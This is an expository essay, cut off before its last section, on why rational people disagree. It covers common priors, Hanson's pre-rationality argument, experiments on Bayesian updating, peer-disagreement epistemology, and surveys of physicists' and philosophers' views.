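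In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) questioned whether the stage at which people supposedly have a common prior makes sense. On one reading, the prior is only a convenient way to represent what people now believe about the world and about each other's beliefs. Nobody was ever at that stage, so it is meaningless to say that everyone had the same beliefs then. On the other reading, the stage is real, but Gul considered this "distinctively non-Bayesian" and thought the common prior was still a problem. Aumann replied the same year that the assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted in Lederman), which is the claim that subjectivists dispute.

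In a 1985 working paper, Aumann gave an "empty shell" argument, which he left out of the published version. He imagined people as shells without any identity yet. The shells are all alike, so they should start with the same beliefs, and each then learns who it is as one more piece of information. Gilboa objects that a rational being that doesn't know who it is from the start can never find out.

### How different are the priors?

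Exactly equal priors would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing forced people to have them. *Most games violate the common priors doctrine* (Nyarko, 2010) proves that among all the beliefs players could have about each other, those that fit a common prior have measure zero. Roughly, someone who picked beliefs at random would never pick one of these. However, the same is true of almost any exact equality, such as two people being exactly the same height, so the result doesn't show that people's priors are far apart.

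Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* measures how close people's priors are in a way that allows for the fact that Aumann's theorem can apply even when those priors differ. In his example, there are eight states and two people. The first person starts out thinking states 7 and 8 are each one and a half times as likely as any other. The second thinks states 5 to 8 are each three times as likely as any of the first four. Then the first learns whether the state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8, and the second learns whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8. Whichever group each person learns, they consider all the states in it equally likely. Their priors differed only on questions that their own information has since answered, so their beliefs are now exactly what they would have been if both had started by treating all eight states as equally likely, and Aumann's theorem applies.

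Hellman therefore takes all the priors that could have led each person to their present beliefs, and finds the closest pair, with one prior from each person. If the distance between these priors is δ on his scale, and the two people's credences for an event are common knowledge, then the credences differ by at most δ. For Ann and Ben, who put the chance of a red bag at 0.5 and 0.2 before anyone drew a marble, δ is 0.3, exactly the difference between their credences.

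The same distance limits betting. With a common prior, two people can't have common knowledge that they both expect to gain from a bet. If the distance is less than one in a billion, two people who each expect to win more than a few pennies may have to stake billions of dollars. So almost-common priors give almost the same results as common ones, and the fear that anything could happen without a common prior was exaggerated.

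Agreement does not strictly require a common prior. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) gives an example in which Alice starts out certain that the state is *a* or *b*, and Bob starts out certain that it is *c* or *d*. If the state is in fact *a* or *b*, both end up assigning probability 1/2 to *a*, and each is certain of the other's credence. But the example is specially constructed, and real people with priors this different would usually fail to agree.

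### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

In most defences of the common prior, writers simply assert that differences in belief require differences in information. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives an argument that starts from the consistency of one person's beliefs.

1. A prior has causes, such as genes and upbringing. Ordinary Bayesian models can't represent a person's beliefs about these causes, because everyone in them is certain of everyone's prior.
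2. Hanson therefore adds an earlier stage, at which people don't yet know which priors they and others will get. A person's credences at this stage are their *pre-prior*. They cover both the ordinary facts and who gets which prior.
3. He then proposes a condition that he calls *pre-rationality*. If a person updates their pre-prior on the news of who got which prior, the result must match the prior they got. In symbols, for person i and any event E,

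   qᵢ(E given p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

   where q is a pre-prior and each p is a prior.
4. Suppose that a gene for optimism makes one sibling put the chance that a new business will succeed at 0.7, and that the other sibling, without the gene, puts it at 0.3. By the condition, the first sibling's pre-prior must give success a probability of 0.7 if the genes fall this way, and 0.3 if they fall the other way round.
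5. But the shuffling of genes between siblings has nothing to do with whether the business will succeed. The pre-prior should therefore give the same probability in both cases, and it can't be both 0.7 and 0.3.

If the siblings accept the usual account of inheritance, they can't both be pre-rational and have different priors. The argument doesn't assume that they share a pre-prior. To be pre-rational and still differ, each would have to believe that a process that tracks the truth produced their own prior but not the other's. Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Each would have to think that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where one really was more likely.

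In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson appeals to the simpler intuition that if someone had used a brain probe to randomly change your prior a few minutes ago, you would probably want to change it back.

In *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, the computer engineer Wei Dai tests the argument on an AI. Its programmer tosses a coin to decide whether the AI will believe that a second coin has a 0.6 or a 0.4 chance of landing heads. The AI gets 0.6 and then learns about the first toss. The two tosses are unrelated, so no pre-prior can satisfy Hanson's condition. Yet the AI has broken no law of probability, and the condition doesn't specify what it should do next. It can't fix the problem just by updating on how its prior was chosen, because it would still give the second coin a 0.6 chance of heads.

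The most damaging case comes from a commenter on Dai's essay. Riana wins a kit for building AIs in a lottery and builds one that correctly believes any lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If Sally had won, she would have built an AI that believed her own tickets had a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI is not pre-rational, because Sally might have built it, but it would be absurd for it to give up a correct belief because its builder might have been superstitious. Hanson accepted that someone who reasonably believes "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" fails his condition. He said he mainly wanted to show that people who are not crazy, and who commonly believe this of each other, do not agree to disagree.

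This is much weaker than a general law of rationality, but part of the argument survives. Abram Demski, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, finds Hanson's intuition hard to reject and compares Dai's AI to a robot whose beliefs a cosmic ray has altered. A well-designed robot would repair itself when it noticed the damage. It also seems reasonable for two people to average their beliefs if they discover that they disagree only because of a genetic accident. Demski's difficulty is that no real person has a pre-prior, so it is unclear why anyone should follow a rule about pre-priors. The argument gives people a good reason to distrust a belief that they can trace to pure chance, but most people can't trace their priors to anything so definite. It also doesn't prove that all rational people must start with the same priors.

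The argument may also prove too much. In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Dai points out that genes and upbringing shape people's values as well as their beliefs, so the same reasoning seems to imply that everyone should have the same values. Hanson replies that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer changes, whereas values are about the person. His reply is also an answer to Morris's question about why probabilities should be less personal than utilities.

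### Does shared evidence remove different priors?

Perhaps the starting points don't matter much in the long run. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people who watch the same endless series of observations and agree on which events in the series have a positive probability. They proved that each person should be certain that their forecasts will merge. As the observations accumulate, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event in the series shrinks to zero.

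Two people can start with the same credence in a claim, see the same evidence, and still end up disagreeing because they differ about how reliable the evidence is. Suppose both start with a credence of 0.5 and then see five reports that support the claim. The first person thinks such reports are right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Each report then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after five reports the odds rise from 1 to 4⁵ = 1,024 and the credence is about 0.999. The second person thinks the reports are right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the source has an interest in misleading people. Each report then multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so after five reports the odds fall to about 0.13 and the credence is about 0.12.

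| Supporting reports seen | Credence if reports are right 80% of the time | Credence if reports are right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.12 |

Two people can start with the same credence in a claim, see the same reports and make no mistakes, yet end up disagreeing. Two people who do this don't have a common prior in Aumann's sense, since that would have to cover the reports as well as the claim.

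More reports needn't bring the two people closer to agreement. If 80% of reports keep supporting the claim, the first person's credence in it approaches 1 and the second's approaches 0. The first is certain that the long-run share of supporting reports will be 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The second is certain that the share will be 40% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Each gives zero probability to both of the long-run shares that the other considers possible, so Blackwell and Dubins's condition fails, even though neither person rules out any finite run of reports.

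In this sort of divergence, neither person could have predicted which way their own credence would move. Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization* that under standard Bayesian assumptions, which he rejects, it is irrational to polarise in a direction one can predict, whatever one's background beliefs or sources of trust. So the example does not excuse someone who knows in advance that reading about a controversy will make them surer of their own side.

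A sensible person would also notice that 80% of the reports support the claim, when they had expected 40% or 60%, and would reconsider how reliable the source is. But this open-mindedness creates a new problem, which *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) analyses. Suppose both people now allow that the source could be right 80% of the time or only 20% of the time. After thousands of reports, 80% support the claim. Either the claim is true and the source is good, or the claim is false and the source is systematically misleading. The reports fit both explanations equally well, so they give no reason to prefer one over the other. Someone who started out thinking a good source nine times as likely as a misleading one ends up 90% confident in the claim, while someone who thought the reverse ends up 10% confident and stays there however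 many more reports come in.

Both now assign an 80% probability to the next report supporting the claim. Their forecasts have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they would, but they still disagree about what the reports mean. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that even vanishingly small uncertainty about the source can leave substantial disagreement after infinitely many observations. Whether it does depends on how quickly the probability people assign to a level of reliability falls as that level gets further from the one they expect.

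In political arguments, two people often agree about what tomorrow's newspapers will report but disagree about whether any of it is true.

Different priors interfere least with agreement when someone can find out the answer directly. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, describes a trader who always knows what a security is worth. If everyone knows this about her, it can't be common knowledge that they disagree with her about its value, whatever their priors are. This is reassuring for questions with an agreed way of checking the answer, such as how much oil is in a well, but long-running disagreements are rarely about such questions.

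### What could greater intelligence repair?

A more intelligent person would make fewer calculation errors, update their beliefs more accurately, keep track of more layers of what others know, and learn more from a colleague's change of mind. If limits in these abilities are the main causes of disagreement in a group, its members should agree more as they become more intelligent.

Greater intelligence would not resolve disagreements that come from different starting points. The two people in the example had already calculated perfectly and still disagreed. Greater intelligence could even widen the gap. If the second person had been worse at probability, they might have assumed that five supporting reports must be at least some evidence, and ended up nearer to the first.

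Intelligence could still help indirectly, by leading people to look for better evidence. Suppose the second person is 99% sure that the source is right 40% of the time but allows a 1% chance that it is right 80% of the time. After the five reports, their credence in the claim is about 15%, and their credence that the source is right 80% of the time has risen from 1% to about 4%. They then test the source on 20 other questions with known answers, and it gets 16 right. That result is about 800 times as likely if the source is right 80% of the time as if it is right 40% of the time. Their credence in the higher accuracy and their credence in the claim both rise to about 97%. An intelligent person is more likely to think of this test, and to have allowed the 1% chance to begin with.

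But the test works only if both people accept the answers to the 20 questions and agree that the source is as reliable on the disputed question as on those. If they disagree about either, they need another test, which will have its own assumptions. Greater intelligence can't guarantee that they will ever find one whose results they interpret the same way. If Hanson is right that a rational person can't keep a prior they know they got by accident, a mind that understood its own origins well enough might give up its prior without a test. But Dai's AI knew exactly where its prior came from and still had no reason, by its own standards, to change it.

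## Do people move towards each other when they learn that they disagree?

The two sides' priors are hard to know in a real dispute, but researchers can set them in a laboratory by telling everyone how likely each possibility is at the start. Researchers also choose what evidence each person sees, so they can work out what a perfect Bayesian would believe at every stage and compare that with what people do.

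Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page published an early experiment of this kind in 1990. Their subjects acted on private evidence, saw a public summary of everyone's actions, and then acted again, over several rounds. After enough rounds, the beliefs of perfect Bayesians would have reflected everything the group knew. The subjects pooled only some of their information, and did so less efficiently than the theory predicts.

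### Evidence that pushes people apart

In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) test a harder case, in which the evidence drives people apart before they can learn from each other. They give the example of a country deciding whether to support rebels against a foreign dictator. The decision depends on how bad the dictator is and how bad the rebels would be. Suppose some citizens think the dictator is terrible and others think he is tolerable, and everyone then learns from the news that the rebels are somewhere in between. The citizens now agree about the rebels, but the first group is more confident that the country should intervene and the second is more confident that it shouldn't.

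The experiment turned this into a betting game for 48 undergraduates, who played in groups of six. Andreoni and Mylovanov picked one of four urns at random, and the subjects bet on whether it belonged to Group 1 or Group 2. Each urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of black and white balls. In the table, "mostly" means three balls out of four.

| Urn | Group | First compartment | Second compartment |
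|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | mostly green | mostly white |
| B | 1 | mostly red | mostly black |
| C | 2 | mostly green | mostly black |
| D | 2 | mostly red | mostly white |

Each subject first saw one private draw from the red-and-green compartment. This draw alone is no evidence for either group, because each group contains one mostly green urn and one mostly red one. But it affects how the subject should interpret later draws. A run of white balls suggests urn A, and so Group 1, to someone who saw a green ball, but urn D, and so Group 2, to someone who saw a red one. After one white ball, the first person should put the chance of Group 1 at 0.625 and the second at 0.375. As more white balls appear, these numbers approach 0.75 and 0.25.

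Neither person has made a mistake, and they started with the same prior. If they told each other which colour they had seen, both would return to 0.5.

In half of the games, all 14 public draws came from the black-and-white compartment. In the other half, they came from both compartments, so the public evidence should eventually outweigh anyone's private draw. The subjects behaved much as the theory predicts. Disagreement became more frequent over the course of the first kind of game and less frequent over the course of the second.

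The last round tested whether people could learn from each other's choices. Instead of drawing a ball, the subjects saw how many bets the whole group had placed on each side so far, and then bet again. If all six were Bayesians and this was common knowledge, they should have agreed, but in 9 of the 24 games they did not. Of the 144 final decisions, 16 went against the side with most of the earlier bets. Practice did not help, as there were two such decisions in the first games, five in the second and nine in the third. The majority was right in 21 of the 24 games, so going against it was usually a mistake.

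On average, subjects gave their own earlier bets about 2.6 times as much weight as other people's, whereas Bayesians would have weighted them equally. Most of this gap came from the roughly 20% of subjects who favoured one group in the first round, even though a single red or green ball gave them no reason to. They later weighted their own bets more than ten times as heavily as other people's. For subjects who had bet correctly in the first round, the ratio was only about 1.5, and the difference from equal weighting could be due to chance.

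Andreoni and Mylovanov think the cause is excessive doubt about other people's reasoning. Disagreement faded when the public draws supplied the missing evidence directly, but persisted when subjects had to infer that evidence from what others had done. Some doubt was reasonable, since one person in five was making an elementary error, but the people who made that error also doubted others the most. Such doubt may not be the only cause, however. In a 2005 experiment on financial markets by Mathias Drehmann and colleagues, subjects gave too much weight to their own information even when they could see other people's information directly.

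### Do abler people agree more?

Andreoni and Mylovanov did not measure cognitive ability, but *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2023) did, in an experiment with 672 online workers in the United States. The workers first took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive answer that is wrong. For example, if a mug and a widget cost $2.30 together and the mug costs $2.00 more than the widget, the widget seems to cost 30 cents but actually costs 15. The median score was four out of seven.

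The workers then played in pairs. A computer chose with equal probability between an Orange urn, in which two thirds of the balls were orange, and a Purple urn, in which two thirds were purple. Both members of a pair watched it draw 30 times from the chosen urn, returning the ball after each draw. After every draw, each person reported how likely they thought it was that the urn was Orange, and then guessed what their partner had reported.

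The experiment shows how much people disagree when they have the same prior and the same evidence. It can't show how they respond to disagreement, because nobody saw their partner's reports. Each orange ball doubles the odds of the Orange urn and each purple ball halves them, so two perfect reasoners would always agree. Any disagreement must come from mistakes or carelessness. After 30 draws, perfect reasoners would typically be about 99.9% sure which urn it was.

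The table gives the averages that Evdokimov and Garfagnini's regressions imply for workers who knew nothing about their partner's score. All figures are in percentage points.

| | No questions right | All seven right |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the correct probability | 41 | 21 |
| Disagreement they expected with their partner | 14 | 8 |
| Actual disagreement with a partner who had the same score | 29 | 28 |

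Workers with higher scores were much more accurate, but the last row counts against the idea that ability itself brings agreement. Two people with the same score were nearly 30 points apart on average, and it made almost no difference whether both had scored high or both had scored low. The gap between partners' scores did predict disagreement. Each additional question in that gap added 1.2 points, so a pair at opposite ends of the scale would be about 8 points further apart than a pair with equal scores.

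Better reasoners were much closer to the truth but no closer to each other, probably in part because low scorers reacted too little to each draw. This error keeps estimates near 50%, where they are wrong but fairly close together. High scorers made this error less, but they were just as prone as everyone else to neglect what earlier draws had shown. People who neglect earlier draws to different degrees will reach different estimates from the same evidence.

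Perfect reasoners would agree completely in this game, so ability must produce agreement at some level, but these workers were far below it. The regression fits a straight line, which could hide a fall in disagreement among pairs who both had top scores, and it isn't precise enough to rule out an overall decline of a few points. Some pairs with equal scores must also have differed in ability, because there were only seven questions.

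As partners saw more evidence over the 30 draws, their average disagreement grew by about five points, except among workers who had learned that their partner's score was low, for whom there was no clear trend.

More able workers were also more likely to overlook the disagreement. Those who scored above the median guessed about half the time that their partner's estimate was identical to their own, while those who scored below it did so 28.5% of the time. Workers expected slightly more disagreement when Evdokimov and Garfagnini told them that their partner had scored in the bottom half, but being told that the partner had scored in the top half made no difference. Able people seem to assume that others reason as they do, which would give them little reason to ask what others think.

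### Arguments outside the laboratory

On the Reddit forum Change My View, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a badge called a delta. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) studied 3,051 posts with more than 290,000 comments. They used language models to label which of ten kinds of strategy replies used, then estimated how each was related to winning a delta.

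Conceding a point had the strongest positive association with success (coefficient 0.86), followed by showing empathy (0.39). Replies did worse when they challenged the poster's assumptions or arguments (−0.37) and slightly worse when they used logic and evidence (−0.16).

This doesn't show that evidence backfires. Some replies labelled as using logic and evidence may have mentioned evidence without using it well, and the labelling had only limited human oversight. Someone who concedes a point may also have agreed with more of the post to begin with, which leaves less disagreement to resolve. The forum attracts people who are willing to change their minds, so its users are probably easier to persuade than most.

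Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession works by bringing people's background beliefs closer together, including beliefs about whether the speaker means well. People are then more likely to interpret later evidence the same way. This fits Andreoni and Mylovanov's finding that people learn little from those whose reasoning they distrust.

Freeborn and colleagues also describe a much more hostile dispute, over Christine Blasey Ford's accusation that the US Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh had sexually assaulted her. Both testified to a Senate committee in 2018. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans in one poll were unsure whom to believe, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. Days afterwards, only 22% were unsure, but both had gained believers, with 45% now believing Ford and 33% believing Kavanaugh. By then, 73% of Democrats believed her and 74% of Republicans believed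 him. As with the rebels and the dictator, the same public evidence probably meant different things to people with different background beliefs.

### Are typical disagreements honest?

The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people give so much weight to their own opinions because they have *self-favouring priors*, which means that each person starts out believing that they reason better than others, whatever the evidence. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists surveyed expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

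A single belief of this kind could produce disagreement about almost anything. What people think about a topic depends partly on accidents, such as their mood when they first heard about it. If two people each think the other is more easily misled by such accidents, neither will move far enough towards the other. Cowen and Hanson find this more plausible than the idea that people are born with different priors on every topic, because human DNA could not encode that many opinions.

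Priors that favour oneself are hard to defend. Suppose John thinks he reasons better than Mary. His education or experience could be a good reason to think so, but the mere fact that he is John could not. John can also see that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary was the better reasoner.

Cowen and Hanson ask which priors people accept in others, and leave open which priors are rational. People condemn self-favouring beliefs in others but hold such beliefs themselves. They complain, for example, about a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, and about a manager who trusts his own engineering judgement over that of better-qualified staff. Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest because of this double standard. In their view, most people believe what they say in an argument, and self-deception keeps them from noticing it.

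Some of their evidence is thin. They point out that people can usually predict which way an opponent will disagree with them, although Hanson had proved that Bayesians with a common prior could not publicly predict this. They cite an unpublished 2004 laboratory experiment by Hanson and William Nelson, but don't give its design or numbers. They also say, without offering data, that people with high IQs seem no less likely to disagree than others. Evdokimov and Garfagnini later found some support for this claim in their equally matched pairs.

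They call a person *meta-rational* if they honestly seek the truth, understand the theory of disagreement and have no self-favouring prior. Two such people who talked for long enough should recognise each other and stop having dishonest disagreements. If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational, and each person has C long conversations with people picked at random, the expected number of such pairs is

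f²CN / 2

If only one in 10,000 of two million academics is meta-rational, and each academic has 1,000 long conversations, there should be ten pairs of meta-rational academics who have talked at length. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart perhaps from some cult-like relationships, and conclude that meta-rational people must be extremely rare or unable to recognise each other. But it's hard to see why they would have heard of ten unusually agreeable pairs among two million people.

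One objection to Cowen and Hanson's argument is that people's biases are too messy for the theory to apply. In reply, they describe a company whose employees are often irrational but whose chief executive is not. The chief executive can treat the employees' reports as data and correct for their biases. Two companies run this way would not knowingly disagree in their official statements. Cowen and Hanson think a person with a similar "rational core" could correct for their own biased impressions in the same way, but they doubt that many people have such a core in control most of the time.

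Another reply is to accept self-favouring priors and stop criticising other people for having them. Cowen and Hanson allow this and admit that such priors can be useful. For example, scientists who are too optimistic about their own projects may work harder and discover more. When Cowen and Hanson asked other academics about trying to disagree less, many said it would feel dishonest or make them less human.

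People may also only appear to disagree about the facts. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested that people have roughly the same priors but want different things, and pretend otherwise. If so, a dispute that seems to be about whether a policy works may really be about whether its results are worth having. Cowen and Hanson would object that people strongly feel they are sincere when they argue about facts. But Cowen and Hanson's own account relies on self-deception, and people could be deceiving themselves about this too.

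Lederman's work, described in the previous section, also shows that persistent disagreement doesn't have to come from anyone's high opinion of themselves, because people with the same prior can disagree if they are unsure how others think. Andreoni and Mylovanov's data suggest that both explanations are partly right. Their subjects favoured their own information on average, but about a fifth did so to an extreme degree, and the others may hardly have done so at all.

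### What should epistemic peers do?

Philosophers have debated how people should respond to disagreement, mostly disagreement between *epistemic peers*. Your epistemic peer on a question is someone about as well informed as you and about as able to judge it.

The standard example comes from David Christensen's 2007 article *Epistemology of Disagreement*. You and some friends go out to dinner and agree to split the bill equally. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but a friend who is as good at mental arithmetic as you are gets $45. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident in your answer, and about equally confident in your friend's.

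A rough calculation supports him. Suppose you and your friend each get such sums right 90% of the time, independently. Then there is a 9% chance that only you are right, a 9% chance that only your friend is, and a 1% chance that you are both wrong. If you are unlikely to make the same mistake, your answers will differ about 19% of the time. So when you learn that they differ, you should put the chance that you are right at 9/19, or about 47%.

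The view that you should move towards a peer who disagrees with you is called *conciliationism*. Adam Elga defends a strong version, on which you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. He argues that the alternative has an absurd consequence. Suppose you could favour your own answer every time you and your friend disagreed. After many disagreements, you would have concluded that you were usually right and your friend usually wrong, so you would seem to have evidence that you were the better judge without ever having checked an answer.

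According to *steadfast* views, you may sometimes keep your opinion when a friend disagrees. Thomas Kelly argues that what you should believe depends on all your evidence, including the original evidence about the question, and not just on the disagreement. If you assessed that evidence correctly and your friend did not, you are not in the same position, even if neither of you can tell who made the mistake. As Freeborn and colleagues explain, Kelly also worries about counting evidence twice. If you have already taken into account everything your friend's opinion is based on, it is not obvious that the opinion adds anything.

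In the restaurant example, your friend's answer gives you no new information about the bill, but it is good evidence about whether you added it up correctly. Kelly's point about the original evidence is harder to answer. If two peers both badly misread the evidence in the same direction, then under the equal weight view they should settle somewhere between their two mistakes, and it would be strange to call the result reasonable just because they had compromised.

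If you split the difference with each person you meet, your final credence also depends on the order in which you meet them, which it shouldn't. Suppose your credence is 0.8. If you meet a peer at 0.4 and then one at 0.2, you move to 0.6 and then to 0.4. If you meet them in the opposite order, you move to 0.5 and then to 0.45. This is a problem for that particular rule rather than for conciliationism in general, since you could avoid it by recording everyone's original credence and averaging them all.

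Both sides of this debate think that if two peers share all their evidence and still disagree, somebody has usually made a mistake. Conciliationists think anyone who refuses to move towards the other's view has made one. Kelly thinks that only the person who misjudged the evidence may have. If more intelligent people make fewer mistakes of both kinds, they should disagree less. But this doesn't follow if the same evidence can justify more than one opinion, as subjective Bayesians believe.

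A well-known objection to conciliationism is that it undermines itself. Many able philosophers reject it after studying the same arguments as its defenders. If its defenders regard these critics as peers, conciliationism requires them to become less confident in it. Elga responded by exempting conciliationism from its own requirement. He argued that any coherent rule for forming beliefs has to endorse itself, because otherwise it could require people both to follow it and to follow a rival rule. Critics find this exception too convenient. Others accept that conciliationists should lose confidence in their view, but point out that a view can be true even when people have good reason to doubt it.

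In moral and political disputes, conciliationism may require little change even if it is correct. Equal weight requires people to move towards each other only if they think they are equally good judges of the question. Elga considers two people who disagree about abortion. They are also likely to disagree about many related questions, such as what makes someone a person and whether there is a God. Each therefore thinks the other is wrong about most of the issues that matter, so they do not regard each other as equally good judges of abortion, and have no reason to.

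## How much do experts disagree, and about what?

Philosophers who write about peer disagreement usually imagine two people disagreeing about one question. Surveys of whole professions show how common such disagreements are among people with similar training who know the same arguments. How much experts disagree seems to depend less on their intelligence than on whether their field has an agreed way to check the answer.

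### Physicists on quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics describes the state of a particle with a mathematical object called the wavefunction. Before a measurement, the wavefunction may describe the particle as being in several places at once, but a measurement always finds it in one. Physicists can calculate the probability of each result very accurately. They disagree about what the wavefunction is and what happens to it during a measurement.

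In 2025, the journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and asked which interpretation of the theory was best. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports the answers of the 1,101 who responded.

| Interpretation | Share | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | A particle has definite properties only when someone measures it, and the observer belongs to a separate, classical world |
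| Epistemic | 17% | The wavefunction describes only an observer's information, so a measurement changes what the observer knows |
| Many worlds | 15% | The wavefunction is real and never collapses, and each possible result happens in a different branch of the universe |
| Pilot wave | 7% | Particles always have definite positions, and a real wave guides them |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | The wavefunction collapses by itself, without any measurement |

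The rest chose less common views, wrote in their own, or had none. The chance that two respondents picked at random would name the same interpretation is about 0.19.

This figure probably overstates how much physicists disagree. Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and the others considered it adequate or merely useful. Two physicists torn between Copenhagen and many worlds may have almost the same credences and still choose different answers. But physicists who choose the same interpretation can also disagree about it. Among supporters of Copenhagen, 29% thought the wavefunction represented something real, while 63% thought it was only information about the probabilities of different results.

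Copenhagen, the most popular interpretation, was least popular among specialists. Almost half of the experimental physicists chose it, compared with 33% of theorists and 20% of people who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory. The physicist Carlo Rovelli told Gibney that someone who uses the theory in a laboratory every day doesn't need to go beyond Copenhagen. Robert Spekkens, who works on foundations, thinks many of its supporters have never examined it. If he is right, some of the agreement on Copenhagen is homogenisation, which weakens when people study the question for themselves.

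The specialists show little sign of converging on something else. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a 2011 poll of 33 leading thinkers in the field, whose opinions also differed widely. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke down Nature's results by career stage and found a similar diversity of views in every generation, so younger physicists have not formed a consensus that older ones reject.

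A second large survey had similar results. In *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), 35.7% of 1,675 respondents chose Copenhagen, 11% chose many worlds and 5% chose consistent histories. Nature had grouped consistent histories with many worlds, which it later acknowledged was a mistake.

These physicists use the same equations and know the same experimental results, but they still disagree because the interpretations make broadly the same predictions. This resembles the case that Acemoglu and colleagues analysed, in which two people agree about what they will observe next but never agree about what it means. Each interpretation also has a drawback. Many worlds requires a vast number of universes that nobody can visit, while some epistemic views give up on describing a single reality for all observers. The physicist Renato Renner thinks that which drawbacks someone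 will accept depends on personal preference as well as training. A Bayesian would call this a difference in priors, which better calculation would not remove.

Experiments can still narrow the choice. Tests based on John Bell's work have ruled out theories in which particles both have definite properties before measurement and respond only to their immediate surroundings. In Nature's survey, 58% of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the remaining views.

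On questions where interpretations of the data make different predictions, new data may already be changing opinions. At a 2024 conference in Copenhagen, 38% of the physicists surveyed thought that a cosmological constant, a form of energy whose density never changes, was driving the accelerating expansion of the universe, while 16% favoured an energy that varies over time. In the 2025 survey that Afshordi and colleagues report, the shares were 24% and 26%. Between the two surveys, a new analysis of a large map of galaxies suggested that the energy might vary. The surveys sampled different people, so the new data may explain only part of the shift. If physicists were responding to the evidence, it has so far left them more divided. This would be expected if they are partway through correcting a shared error, but the older view may still turn out to be right.

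### Philosophers on philosophy

Experiments can rarely settle philosophers' disputes. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), David Chalmers measured a field's progress by how far its members converge on the truth about its big questions, and judged that philosophy makes less progress than the hard sciences.

Chalmers and David Bourget have surveyed philosophers twice. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) gives the results of the second survey, from 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The last column gives the chance that two random respondents would agree, treating anyone who gave some other answer as disagreeing with everyone.

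| Question | Leading answer | Main alternative | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is abortion in the first trimester permissible? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% | 0.68 |
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, 80% | Only minds or ideas exist, 7% | 0.64 |
| Would you enter a machine that simulates a pleasant life? | No, 77% | Yes, 13% | 0.61 |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% | 0.60 |
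| Is there a God? | No, 67% | Yes, 19% | 0.48 |
| Is time travel metaphysically possible? | Yes, 42% | No, 41% | 0.35 |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No, 42% | Yes, 38% | 0.32 |
| Does judging an act wrong in itself motivate a person to avoid it? | Yes, 41% | No, 39% | 0.32 |

The philosophers agreed more about some practical moral questions than about the theories that might answer them. On ethical theory, 37% favoured virtue ethics, which focuses on good character; 32% favoured deontology, which focuses on duties; and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one. Philosophers who start from different theories may have independently reached the same verdict on abortion. But selection could also explain the agreement, since the respondents were politically unusual, with 53% favouring socialism and 30% capitalism.

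Between 2009 and 2020, opinion in comparable departments changed little. The largest change on any of the 30 repeated questions was 7.5 percentage points, away from the view that the standards for saying someone "knows" something are the same in every context. Among people who answered both surveys, most changes were under two points. Bourget and Chalmers take this as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, although small net changes could also result from people moving in opposite directions.

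The changes also did not make philosophers more alike overall. More of them accepted compatibilism, the already popular view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. On other questions, the minority view gained support. In 2009, more philosophers thought aesthetic value was objective than subjective, but by 2020 this had reversed in the departments compared.

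Asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, 70% of the philosophers surveyed said yes and 19% said no. Most therefore reject the assumption that would make persistent disagreement a sign that somebody has reasoned badly. Philosophers also seem unaware of how much they disagree. In an earlier paper, *What do philosophers believe?* (2014), Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about how common different views were in their profession. The profession's overall opinions are therefore not common knowledge, which Aumann's theorem would require them to be.

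### Economists on policy

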